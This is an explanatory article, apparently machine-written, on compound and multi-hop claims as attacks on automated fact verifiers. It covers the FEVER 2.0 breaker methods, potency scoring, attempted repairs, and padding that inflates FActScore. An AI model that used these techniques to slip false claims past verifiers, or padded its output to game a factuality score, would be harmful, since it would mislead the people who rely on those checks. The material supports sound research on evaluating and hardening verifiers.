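# Compound and multi-hop claims as an attack on automated fact verification

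## What is a compound claim, and how does an automated verifier check one?

An automated fact verifier is a program that takes a written claim, looks for evidence in a source such as Wikipedia or the open web, and returns a verdict. Much of the research follows a pattern set in 2018 by FEVER, a large dataset of short claims to be checked against Wikipedia.

A compound claim is true only if several separate statements are true. Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), in *DeSePtion*, give the example "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author", which is false if either part is false. A careful person with a search engine could check both parts without much trouble. But researchers had trained and tested early verifiers mostly on one-part claims, and in 2019 they showed that joining facts together, or describing a person instead of naming them, could make good systems fail.

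### Finding the evidence and judging it

Most verifiers first retrieve evidence and then compare it with the claim, a design that Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, still call the dominant one. An early version is the easiest to follow. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, published it as a baseline alongside their dataset, and it runs like this:

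1. Find documents. The program compares the words and word pairs in the claim with those on each Wikipedia page, gives rare words more weight, and keeps the five closest pages.
2. Select sentences. It ranks the sentences on those pages by their similarity to the claim and keeps five. If the source contains tables, this step has to pick out cells too, as the baseline in *FEVEROUS* (2021) does.
3. Compare them with the claim. A neural network trained on textual entailment (deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or neither) takes the selected sentences, joined end to end, together with the claim.
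4. Give a verdict. The network outputs one of three labels.

Later steps can't recover anything that an earlier step drops. On the development set, the claims reserved for tuning a system, the five retrieved pages contained everything needed for 55.3% of the claims that require evidence. After sentence selection, the remaining text contained everything needed for 44.2%. The entailment network did much better when Thorne and colleagues gave it the right sentences, with 80.8% of its verdicts correct. On the test set, the full baseline gave the right verdict for 50.9% of claims, or 31.9% when it also had to produce the right evidence.

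Twenty-three teams tried to improve on this in a contest later that year. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that most kept the same layout but differed in how they merged several sentences into one verdict, a step known as aggregation. The winning team joined the sentences into a single string. Another team judged each sentence against the claim separately and fed the results to a small network, and a third team took a majority vote. The choice may not matter much when a single sentence settles the claim, but it can matter a great deal for a compound claim. If four sentences confirm one part and a fifth contradicts the other, a majority vote returns the wrong verdict even though the verifier has all the evidence it needs.

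Verifiers built on large language models have kept these stages and added others. In the pipeline of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model splits a complex claim into parts (decomposition), gathers evidence, then writes a justification and a verdict. Other systems let the model steer the search and request more evidence when its confidence is low. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "search control", the choice of what to look for and when to stop, as a separate operation from retrieval, the selection of at most eight passages, and judgement.

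Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck for such systems, because accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced retrieved evidence with the annotators' own. Pavlíček and colleagues got a less clear result when they ran a small open model, with 9 billion parameters, on 100 FEVER claims. The model gave the right verdict for 81% of claims when it searched a store of 46 relevant passages, and for 62% when it searched all 5.4 million pages of the Wikipedia snapshot. Nearly all of the drop came from claims that the evidence cannot settle. Once the store held pages on the right subject, the model gave a firm verdict where it should have abstained. A result from a model this small is weak evidence about the best verifiers of 2026, but it is a reason not to blame every error on retrieval.

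### The FEVER dataset and its two scores

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims about the page's subject, each with a single piece of information. They could also use the pages linked from that sentence. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, swapping one entity for another, or making them more general or more specific. The claims are short, averaging 9.4 words and punctuation marks.

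In a second round, annotators who had not seen the source sentence gave each claim one of three verdicts. Supported and Refuted mean that sentences in Wikipedia give strong reason to believe the claim true or false. Not Enough Info means that nothing in Wikipedia settles it. The line between Refuted and Not Enough Info is partly a convention. For example, annotators were advised to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as Not Enough Info, even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. For every Supported or Refuted claim, they also marked the sentences that justify the verdict, called the gold evidence.

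Label accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict, regardless of the evidence the verifier found. The stricter FEVER score counts a Supported or Refuted claim only if the verifier also returns at least one complete set of gold evidence. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, illustrate this with the claim "Lily James has been on TV". One complete set is a single sentence saying that she began her career in a British television series. The other pairs a sentence about her role in *Downton Abbey* with a sentence from a different page that identifies *Downton Abbey* as a television drama. A verifier that answers Supported and returns only the first sentence of that pair gets credit for label accuracy but not on the FEVER score.

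The winner of the 2018 contest reached 68.21% label accuracy and a FEVER score of 64.21%. A program that always answers Not Enough Info scores 33.33% on both measures, about half as much, because the test set has equal numbers of each verdict and Not Enough Info requires no evidence. The same scoring also rewards a cautious verifier. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, found that one system held up better than its rivals on reworded claims partly because it fell back on Not Enough Info when it could not find suitable evidence.

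### Conjunctions, chains and operations

Researchers often group several kinds of difficult claim together. Hidey and colleagues use the heading "multiple propositions" both for sentences joined with "and" and for claims that need evidence from several pages. Their motivating example, "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa", contains no "and". Distinguishing these kinds of claim is useful because they cause difficulty at different stages of the pipeline.

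A conjunction states several facts about one subject. For example, a claim might say that Janet Leigh was an author and also link her to New York. The verifier can easily find her Wikipedia page because the claim names her. The page has evidence that she was an author but does not mention New York. The last stage is harder, because the verifier must notice that its evidence covers only one part of the claim and then combine two different findings into one verdict. A longer conjunction also makes it harder to select evidence, because a few sentences must cover every part.

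In a multi-hop chain, the verifier needs one fact before it can look for the next. Pavlíček and colleagues constructed the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France" to depend on three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. If these are in three documents, the claim has three hops, a hop being one document that the verifier must consult. Mira and Alder are bridge entities, which are people or things that the claim describes without naming. The difficulty is in retrieval, because the only content word that the passage about Alder shares with the claim is "France". A search on the claim's own words can easily miss that passage, and the verifier cannot identify Alder as something to search for until it has read about Mira. FEVER has a few claims of this kind, such as "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA", which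 needs the page on the riots and the page on Los Angeles County. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) extended the chain to as many as four articles.

The third structure requires an operation over the evidence: counting, comparing or ruling something out. Hidey and colleagues turned "in 2001" into "4 years before 2005". The right page is no harder to find and still gives the date, but the comparison stage now has to subtract. This claim still makes a single statement, so it is not strictly compound, but it belongs with the others because matching it to a sentence is again not enough. Ruling something out also makes the search harder, because the area of Lesotho alone cannot show that every other country in Africa is larger.

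Real sentences often combine these features. "The founder of Acme was born in France and started the firm before turning thirty" joins two parts, leaves the founder unnamed, and requires subtracting the founder's birth date from the firm's founding date. If a verifier gets the claim wrong, the error alone does not show which of the three caused the mistake.

### Why verifiers trained on FEVER were exposed

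Hidey and colleagues found that 83.18% of the Supported and Refuted claims in FEVER's development set require a single piece of evidence, and 89% require a single Wikipedia page. Thorne and colleagues had similarly reported, when they published the dataset, that 16.82% of claims need more than one sentence of evidence and 12.15% need more than one page.

Teams in the 2018 FEVER competition had far more to gain from doing better on simple claims than from learning to handle complicated ones. One third of the development set is labeled Not Enough Info. A verifier that could never combine two sentences, but was otherwise perfect, would correctly judge all of that third and 83% of the rest, for a FEVER score of about 89%. The winner scored 25 points lower. The fourth-place team, Papelo, concentrated on single-hop claims alone.

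A system that two members of Hidey's team had entered in the 2018 contest retrieved all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence of evidence, but only 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed three or more. An average over the whole dataset mostly hides this drop. In *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, the organisers, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), list the lack of claims requiring multi-hop inference or reasoning about time among the dataset's shortcomings. Their second contest invited teams to write claims that would defeat existing verifiers.

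*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) still includes FEVER as a standard single-hop benchmark, alongside harder ones. Many current verifiers run on general-purpose language models, which are trained on far more than FEVER's short sentences, so the 2018 figures cannot be applied to newer systems without retesting.

### What counts as an attack, and how to score one

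In this setting, an attack is a well-formed, correctly labelled claim that the verifier gets wrong. The attacker leaves the verifier and its sources alone, whereas in an evidence attack someone plants false documents for the search to find. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) catalogue 38 claim attacks, most of them tested on FEVER or its successor. They insist that an effective attack must keep the claim fluent and its label correct. Otherwise, a failure may show only that the verifier is sensitive to noise.

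The writer of such a claim may be a tester looking for weaknesses in the verifier or a propagandist spreading a falsehood. A tester counts every wrong verdict as a success, including when the verifier refutes a true claim, and this is the usual measure of success. A propagandist gains most from a verdict of Supported, but also gains something from Not Enough Info, which does not refute the claim.

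That measure is potency. For each verifier, take the gap between its FEVER score on the attack claims and a perfect score. Average the gaps, then multiply by the share of claims that are correct, meaning grammatical, properly labelled and within the rules of the task:

potency = share correct × average of (1 − FEVER score)

Suppose two verifiers score 30% and 50% on a set of attack claims. They fall short of 100% by 70 and 50 points, an average gap of 60. If 90% of the claims are correct, the potency is 0.9 × 60, or 54%. The same verifiers score 20% and 40% on a second set, a larger average gap of 70 points, but if only half of that set's claims are correct, its potency is 35%.

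Thorne and colleagues met this problem when they compared ways of generating attacks automatically. A program that paraphrased FEVER claims produced an average gap of 65.64 points across six verifiers, the largest of any method they tried, but only 34% of its claims were correct, giving it a potency of 22.32%. Handwritten rewriting rules had a slightly smaller gap, 63.16 points, but 89.5% of their claims were correct, for a potency of 56.53%. The rules still made occasional errors. One turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer", and failing on that sentence is not much of a weakness in a verifier.

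Even unaltered FEVER claims had a potency of 43.46% in the same experiment, because the six verifiers made so many mistakes. An attack with a potency of 50% is therefore only a little worse for these systems than normal use. Potency also depends on which verifiers are included in the average. Because it is based on the FEVER score, a correct verdict with incomplete evidence counts as a failure.

The papers also use "potency" for different measures. Hidey and colleagues report a potency of 68.51% for their attack claims, and an "adjusted potency" of 55.79% after multiplying by the share of claims that were correct (81.44%). In their account of the 2019 contest, the organisers list the 55.79% figure as "potency".

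## How did the FEVER 2.0 attackers build compound claims, and how well did they work?

The 2019 contest had three phases, in which builders submitted verifiers trained on FEVER, breakers wrote claims to defeat them, and fixers tried to correct the weaknesses those claims exposed. The breakers targeted eight systems, which were the four best from 2018, the original baseline and three new entries. According to Thorne and colleagues, a breaker team could test 50 claims at a time, twice a day, and see how each system scored. It then submitted up to 1,000 new claims, split equally among the three verdicts. The organisers checked every claim for grammar and labelling, gave half of them to the fixers and kept the other half as a blind test.

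Two teams relied heavily on compound claims. Hidey and colleagues, at Columbia University, lengthened existing FEVER claims. TMLab, a team at Samsung's research institute in Poland, used a language model to write new ones.

### Columbia: adding to existing claims

Hidey and colleagues started with claims from FEVER's development set. Each claim already had a verdict and, if it was Supported or Refuted, gold evidence, so they only had to work out what their addition changed.

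A program built the conjunctions. It looked for two claims about the same subject, replaced the subject of one with a connective such as "and", and joined them. The new verdict followed from the old ones:

- Supported if both parts were Supported
- Refuted if at least one part was Refuted
- Not Enough Info otherwise

One conjunction states that Sally Hawkins acts in the film *Blue Jasmine* and that the film was shot in San Francisco. Its verdict is Not Enough Info. The method takes little effort and needs no new evidence. However, the finished set has 54 conjunctions marked Refuted, 75 marked Not Enough Info and none marked Supported, so the results don't show whether the verifiers would have accepted a true conjunction.

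The team wrote its multi-hop claims by hand. It started with a claim whose evidence came from a single Wikipedia page, picked another person or thing mentioned in that evidence that had its own page, and added a detail that could be checked on that second page. For example, it added "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon" to "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film". A verifier has to find the director's name, Shane Black, on the film's page and then check the detail on Black's page.

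Even this example is hard to label. Black is American, so the addition of "Danish" looks false. But "Shakira is Canadian" was labeled Not Enough Info because she could hold a second citizenship, and so could Black.

The multi-hop claims also vary in how hard their evidence is to find. Verifying "Goosebumps was directed by Rob Letterman the person who co-wrote Shark Tale" takes two pages, but the claim names Letterman, so a search on its own words could find both. The claim about *The Nice Guys* doesn't name its bridge entity, which makes the second page much harder to find. The published scores average over both kinds of claim.

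For another 50 claims, the team added a phrase that could not be confirmed from Wikipedia, such as "born in Seattle" after a claim about the musician Duff McKagan's citizenship. All 50 are labeled Not Enough Info. The remaining claims in the Columbia set contain altered dates, comparisons between events, ambiguous names or substituted words.

The paper's text and table give slightly different counts. The text lists 417 claims with multiple propositions, 313 about time and 270 with changes of wording, for a total of 1,000. The table's rows add up to 466, 313 and 220, for a total of 999. Counting the 50 uncheckable claims as changes of wording would make the table match the text for that group and leave it one claim short for multiple propositions. The table is probably more reliable, because its columns add up to exactly 333 claims for each verdict, the equal split that the contest required.

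### TMLab: mixing two linked pages

In *TMLab*, Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019) wanted claims that no single sentence of evidence could settle. They started with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continues a given text, and added a second input, a list of words to use in the continuation. During training, the model received the opening of a Wikipedia article and 20% to 60% of the words in the next sentence, and learned to produce that sentence and the ones after it. The team added some irrelevant words to the list so that the model would not simply copy everything on it.

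To produce a claim, the program did the following:

1. It picked a random article, A, and then an article, B, linked from A's first five sentences. It rejected B if the two titles shared a word, or if the link in A displayed B's exact title.
2. It gave the model sentences from both articles, leaving out B's second sentence and any sentence that linked to B.
3. It took 20% to 60% of the words in B's second sentence as the words to work in.
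4. It put A's title at the end of the text, so that the model continued with a sentence about A.
5. It discarded outputs that were very short or long, too close to A's first sentence, or contained numbers missing from A.

The output is a sentence about one subject that includes material from another subject's page. For example, the program paired the article on Remmina, a remote desktop client, with the article on Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP). The model generated a claim that Remmina is "a standalone RDP client for Windows" and must run on a Linux system. Remmina's article describes it as software for Linux and similar systems, so the Windows part is false.

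Columbia's conjunctions came with a verdict, but people had to label each of these sentences. Two linguists did so independently and agreed on only 58.5%. In the end, 72.6% were Refuted, 13.7% were Not Enough Info and 4.3% were Supported, while the remaining 9.4% contained language errors. Mixing facts from two pages had produced mostly false claims, but the contest required equal numbers of each verdict. The team therefore wrote 51 of its 155 claims by hand, using double negatives, comparisons, calculations and long chains of reasoning.

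### Scores by team and by construction

TMLab won the breakers' phase. In the table below, raw potency is the average shortfall from a perfect FEVER score, before weighting by the share of correct claims.

| Team | Claims in blind test | Correct claims | Raw potency | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 84.8% | 78.8% | 66.8% |
| Columbia | 501 | 81.4% | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 64.7% | 79.7% | 51.5% |
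| Organisers' rewriting rules | 498 | 82.3% | 60.3% | 49.7% |

NbAuzDrLqg, a team that wrote its claims mostly by hand, had a higher raw potency than TMLab, but the organisers rejected more than a third of its claims in their checks. A fifth entry, from a team called Papelo, reached a potency of 64.8% but did not qualify because all its claims were Not Enough Info.

These totals are a poor guide to which construction works best, since each team submitted a mixture. The organisers also published averages for each type of claim across the eight verifiers, counting only claims that had passed their checks:

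| Construction | Claims | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, multi-hop | 130 | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| Columbia, conjunction | 50 | 42.5% | 38.3% |
| Columbia, uncheckable phrase | 20 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| TMLab, generated by the model | 44 | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| Columbia, word replacement | 71 | 29.1% | 28.9% |

The same eight systems averaged a FEVER score of 58.3% on FEVER's ordinary test set. Their average was about 27 points lower on multi-hop claims, and about 20 points lower on conjunctions and on generated claims. The samples are small, though, and scores varied a lot between systems. For conjunctions, Thorne and colleagues report a spread of 18 points either side of the average.

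The generated claims were less damaging than the multi-hop ones, even though TMLab won. Their FEVER score of 38.1% corresponds to a raw potency of about 62%, well below the 78.8% for TMLab's whole test set, so the team's other claims must have raised its average. Those included nine paraphrases for which no verifier gave a correct verdict with complete evidence. In their survey, Liu and colleagues attribute that zero score to the generated claims, but the organisers' results list it for the paraphrases.

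Word replacement was slightly more effective than multi-hop reasoning, although it adds no facts to the claim. A typical edit changes "began filming" to "began shooting". The comparison is a little unfair, because Columbia used a search procedure to find substitutions that made a trained model fail, whereas people wrote the multi-hop claims. Still, these verifiers could fail on small changes of wording, so a failure on a compound claim may not be a failure to handle several facts.

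### Why some multi-hop claims looked easier

Hidey and colleagues also found that multi-hop claims had a potency of 88% when the correct verdict was Supported and 93% when it was Refuted, but only 50% when it was Not Enough Info.

Much of this follows from the scoring rule, which requires no evidence for Not Enough Info. Suppose a verifier finds the film's page, never reaches the director's page, and answers Not Enough Info. That answer is wrong if the director's page would have settled the claim, but it earns full credit if nothing in Wikipedia would have. A potency of 50% on these claims is therefore weak evidence that the verifiers could identify which fact was missing.

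Columbia's figures imply an average FEVER score of about 10% on the 188 multi-hop claims that are Supported or Refuted. The average on all 287 multi-hop claims is about 24%. A program that always answered Not Enough Info would have scored 34% on the full set, because 99 of the 287 claims have that verdict.

Conjunctions show the reverse pattern, with a potency of 55% on Refuted claims and 63% on Not Enough Info claims. This is probably because the verifier finds the right page easily but overlooks a part of the claim that its evidence does not cover.

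Columbia's 24% is lower than the organisers' 31.5%, and the corresponding potencies are about 76% and 68%. The organisers counted 130 correctly formed claims from the blind test, while Columbia's table covers all 287 that the team submitted. Removing faulty claims should lower the potency, because a verifier that judges a mislabelled claim correctly gets no credit for it. The published figures do not show whether this explains the whole eight-point gap. The organisers' figure is the safer measure of the attack's strength, while Columbia's breakdown is more useful for seeing where the failures occurred.

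### The attempted repair

Columbia had also entered a verifier in the contest and was the only team to submit a repaired version. This version used pointer networks, neural networks that choose items from a list one at a time, taking earlier choices into account.

1. The system gathered candidate pages, using a keyword search, a Google search, and the names and noun phrases in the claim.
2. One pointer network chose five of these pages in sequence. It compared the claim with the page titles only.
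3. Another chose five sentences from those pages in sequence. After each choice it also gave a verdict based on the evidence so far.
4. The system averaged the probabilities behind these verdicts to reach a final answer.

Hidey and colleagues illustrate the idea with the claim "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya". A sentence that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii does not refute the claim until another sentence identifies him as her husband. The network should therefore predict Not Enough Info after the first sentence and Refuted after the second. The team also added hand-written rules for comparing dates.

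The repair helped Columbia's system overall, raising its resilience from 32.9% to 36.6% and its score on ordinary FEVER claims from 67.1% to 68.8%. The contest measured resilience as a system's average FEVER score on the breakers' claims, giving more weight to breakers whose claims were more often correct. Papelo's single-hop verifier from 2018 was still the most resilient, at 37.3%.

The gain did not come from better verdicts on multi-hop claims. On the half of its claims released for development, Columbia reports that the share of multi-hop claims with complete evidence rose from 29% to 45%, while label accuracy fell from 56% to 34%. These percentages match whole numbers of claims out of 86, all of them apparently Supported or Refuted, so it is possible to reconstruct what happened:

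| Multi-hop claims (out of 86) | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence, right verdict | 17 | 15 |
| Complete evidence, wrong verdict | 8 | 24 |
| Incomplete evidence, right verdict | 31 | 14 |
| Incomplete evidence, wrong verdict | 30 | 33 |

Most of the lost accuracy came from claims where the verifier had incomplete evidence. Before the repair, it gave the right verdict on 31 of these, perhaps by guessing or using cues in the wording, so losing those verdicts is not necessarily bad. The drop on claims with complete evidence is more worrying. The repaired system found all the evidence for 14 more claims than before, but it gave the right verdict on two fewer of the claims with complete evidence, and its accuracy on them fell from 68% to 38%.

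Hidey and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned biases in the claims or labels instead of the relation between claim and evidence. The averaging step may also have contributed. The early verdicts on a multi-hop claim should be Not Enough Info, because the evidence is still incomplete, and including them in the average pulls the final answer towards that verdict, which was wrong for all 86 claims. The team ran experiments to choose which steps to average, but for a system trained on FEVER, where most claims need only one piece of evidence. The paper does not break down the wrong answers by verdict, so the averaging explanation remains untested.

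The repair helped other kinds of claim more. Label accuracy rose from 17% to 41% on conjunctions and from 48% to 80% on claims with an uncheckable phrase, and the date rules helped too. The system found complete evidence for conjunctions equally often before and after the repair, so the gain came from better judgement of evidence the verifier already had. On multi-hop claims, the repair improved the search but the verdicts got worse. This shows that a better search can fail to improve the final verdict, though 86 claims and one system are too few to establish a general rule.

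The network that ranked pages used only their titles and could choose only from candidates already gathered, so it could not take the director's name from the page on *The Nice Guys* and start a new search for him. In *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification*, Aly and Vlachos (2022) built a retriever that uses sentences it has already found to choose the next page. On Columbia's two-hop claims, it raised recall of the necessary pages from 54% to 74%. They did not report verdicts for those claims, so their test does not show whether the extra pages would have led to better answers.

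Attackers have since automated this kind of rewriting. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to rewrite claims to fool verifiers that search the web. One of its methods replaces names with indirect descriptions, which turns a single-hop claim into a multi-hop one. One verifier's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%, but that drop also reflects rewrites that added irrelevant facts, double negatives and unusual synonyms.

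## How does one false part escape notice among true ones?

A verifier that judges a claim as a whole gives one verdict, and its design doesn't require it to check each part. In the earlier example, "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author," Leigh's Wikipedia page confirms that she was an author but doesn't mention New York.

A false part can escape notice when most of the claim matches the evidence. The claim that Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author has five content words (Janet, Leigh, New, York and author), and three of them appear on the evidence page. "Janet Leigh was from New York" alone would match on two words out of four, so adding the true part raises the overlap from 50% to 60%. If the claim also said that she was an American actress, and the evidence confirmed it, the overlap would be 71%, but the New York part would be no better supported. A neural network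 doesn't count words like this, but it does rely on matching words and names between claim and evidence, so a claim that mostly matches can look a lot like a true one.

Training on FEVER did little to teach the network that one mismatch makes a whole claim false. Each FEVER claim contains only one piece of information, so a false claim usually had no true part. Hidey and colleagues quote the claim "Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers", for which the evidence gives a completely different name. The network can judge claims like that from an overall impression of whether claim and evidence agree. Many FEVER claims didn't even require a comparison with the evidence. *FEVEROUS* reports that a program that sees only the claim gets about 62% of FEVER verdicts right, against 33% for always giving the same answer.

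The New York part is unsupported rather than false, so the correct verdict is Not Enough Info. If the page contradicted it, the correct verdict would be Refuted. In either case, the verifier may wrongly return Supported because of the match on "author".

### Wrong verdicts with the evidence in hand

The clearest early evidence comes from conjunctions that a Columbia team made by joining pairs of FEVER claims. On the half released for development, the team's baseline system retrieved all the evidence for 92% of the claims that had any, but gave the right verdict for only 17% of conjunctions, so retrieval was not the obstacle.

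The percentages match whole numbers of claims. The baseline got 10 of 59 verdicts right. The 92% apparently means that it found the evidence for 23 of the 25 Refuted claims, since the other 34 were Not Enough Info and had no evidence to find. Even if all 10 correct verdicts were among those 23 claims, the system got the other 13 wrong despite having retrieved the evidence that refuted them.

A score of 17% is also much lower than a program would get by always answering Refuted (42%) or always answering Not Enough Info (58%). Hidey and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers, but the system probably often answered Supported, which was never correct for these conjunctions. If it had only confused Refuted with Not Enough Info, it would have had to pick the wrong one of the two 83% of the time.

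Even the repaired system scored 41%, lower than it would have scored by always answering Not Enough Info. The team credits that 41% to predicting a verdict after each sentence of evidence. The baseline may have been unusually weak on conjunctions, though, because the contest's eight systems averaged 42.5% on them in the blind test.

The part a verifier misses can be a single word. The baseline also failed on "Taran Killam is a stage actor". It had again retrieved the correct evidence, which confirms that Killam is an actor but not that he acts on stage. The claim makes two statements without an "and" to signal it.

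### Scoring by average

A system that checks every part can still lose a false one if it averages the results. The best-known measure of this kind is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to rate long answers written by language models. As *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes it, one model splits the answer into short statements that each convey one piece of information, and another model judges each statement separately. The score, known as factual precision, is a simple share:

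factual precision = supported parts ÷ all parts

If the score is the share of parts that are true, a text with one false part in ten scores 0.9. That may be a fair grade for a biography, where a reader wants to know how much of it to trust. It is misleading for a compound claim, because one false part makes the whole claim false. A verifier with a pass mark below 0.9 would still accept the claim.

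Padding makes this worse. Adding ten obvious truths to the same claim gives it 19 supported parts out of 20 and raises its score to 0.95, even though the false part remains.

Some versions of the measure also reward an answer for containing enough facts. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes one called F1@K, which combines precision with a recall term, defined as the number of supported parts divided by a target K and capped at 1. It was meant to stop models from avoiding errors by giving very short answers, and it doesn't protect against padding. With K set to 10, the original claim scores 0.9 on both terms and overall. The padded claim has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.97.

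In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model could raise its FActScore this way. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, then five years old, to write biographies in two deliberately bad styles. One style was full of obvious facts, and the other repeated easy facts in different words. The last column gives the score after the team's correction.

| Biographies | FActScore | With correction |
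|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.35% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than an ordinary Mistral biography just by stating obvious facts. It did badly when it relied on repetition, probably because a model has to produce a true statement about a person before it can repeat one.

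A second experiment is closer to the case of a false part hidden among true ones. The team had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of the supported statements in clean biographies, merged the results into fluent text, and appended sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones. The effect depends on how much room the score has to rise. On medical questions, where ordinary answers already scored 83.4% on a similar measure that uses web search, adding obvious facts raised the score by only 0.2 points.

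The correction, also called CORE, decides which parts deserve to count before the measure scores them:

1. It gives each part a weight according to how surprising it is. The comparison is with statements that hold for almost any subject of that kind, such as "this person exists". An obvious part gets a weight close to zero.
2. It finds pairs in which one part follows from the other. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" implies "Michael Collins was a pilot", so the two can't both count.
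3. It chooses the set of parts with the highest total weight that contains no such pair.

With CORE, the corrupted biographies never outscored the clean ones. The correction also lowers the scores of text that was not manipulated, by about 4 points for ordinary Mistral biographies and 12 for the medical answers. CORE addresses padding but does not solve the original problem, because it still averages over the parts. A text with nine informative true parts and one informative false part still scores 0.9.

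A stricter way of combining the parts does solve the problem. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, count a sentence as supported only if every part is supported. During training they also try a softer version, the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities of the n parts and takes the nth root. One weak part lowers this more than it lowers an ordinary average. Suppose a verifier gives nine parts a probability of 0.95 and the false part 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.86 and the geometric mean is 0.71. But adding ten more obvious truths at 0.95 raises the geometric mean to 0.82, so padding can still hide the false part. The strict rule rejects the claim however much padding it contains, but it also rejects a true claim if the verifier mistakenly rejects a single part.

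A verifier can also follow the strict rule without scoring parts separately, if its instructions state the rule explicitly. The judging model's prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes the rule "one refuted part refutes a compound claim". It also has the model estimate what fraction of the claim's assertions the evidence addresses, which is the check needed for the Janet Leigh claim.

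### Planted errors and language-model verifiers

More recent tests plant errors in longer texts and count how many a language model catches. When the model has the right source, the results are much better than those of 2019. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model caught 92% of the marked errors in a set of answers when it had the true source, and 61% when it had no source. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered the catch rate by only 2 to 5 points. But even with the true source, the model raised an average of 7.5 false alarms for each error-free answer, so it may have caught some errors only because it flagged so much. When the researchers gave it the wrong source, it caught more errors than with none, but its false alarms rose by 69%.

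In that experiment, the clutter is in the evidence. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) is more relevant to compound claims because the clutter builds up around the error itself. The researchers planted 346 false details in the output of a chain of four models, which acted as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. GPT-4o caught 72.0% of the details at the first stage, 53.2% after the writer had worked them into a narrative, and 50.9% in the final text. A separate retrieval-based check also got worse, dropping from 91.9% to 67.1%, and 82 of the details got past both checks in the final text. This is good evidence that an error becomes harder to detect once it is part of a smooth narrative. It doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the neighbouring true statements, because the later stages also reworded the details.

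A false part may escape notice because the model confirms the main point and doesn't check the rest. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested language models on notes that an AI system had written for its own later use, some of which stated hearsay as fact. On notes from a real system, one model missed 14 of the 20 that a human had marked as misleading. Its explanations included the remark that the note "accurately captures the core fact". A larger model did better but still missed some. A model's explanation doesn't prove how it reached its answer, and the notes had lost a qualification, not a separate fact. The pattern is still the same as when "author" matches and "New York" goes unchecked.

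Moderate alterations can be harder to catch than subtle ones. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models flagged 87.5% of texts with obvious alterations, 76.7% of those with moderate ones and 81.6% of those with subtle ones. They were much worse at marking which words were false, scoring 39.5% on moderate alterations, where 100% is a perfect match. So a model can reject a text without finding the error, which is a problem for anyone who wants to correct it.

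*LongNovel* (2026) planted errors in summaries of novels. The best recall was 79% for false events and 83% for false numbers, the two easiest kinds of error to detect. These figures come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which date from late 2025, and newer models may do better.

Models sometimes accept a text that is false in many places. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had two language models write 92 news stories around a wrong event, time, place or participant. Three models then judged each story as a whole, without a search engine. In 39 of the 276 verdicts, the model accepted a false story as accurate, and in another 21 it rejected the story for a wrong reason. Event errors alone affected 283 of the 697 checkable claims in the stories GPT-4o wrote. A story with a single error should be harder to reject, but the study didn't test that.

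### Does adding more parts make it worse?

Fact-checking studies offer suggestive evidence that a false part is easier to miss among true ones. Magomere and colleagues compared single sentences with passages of several sentences, using four methods of splitting them into parts. On answers from Perplexity's search assistant, all four methods did worse on the longer passages, by 5 to 8 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported passages). On ChatGPT's answers, three of the four did worse. Balanced accuracy also falls when true passages are wrongly rejected, so the drop may not come from missed errors. The problem may be minor for short claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking each part separately made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy on claims with two to four facts, so the model probably wasn't overlooking parts often.

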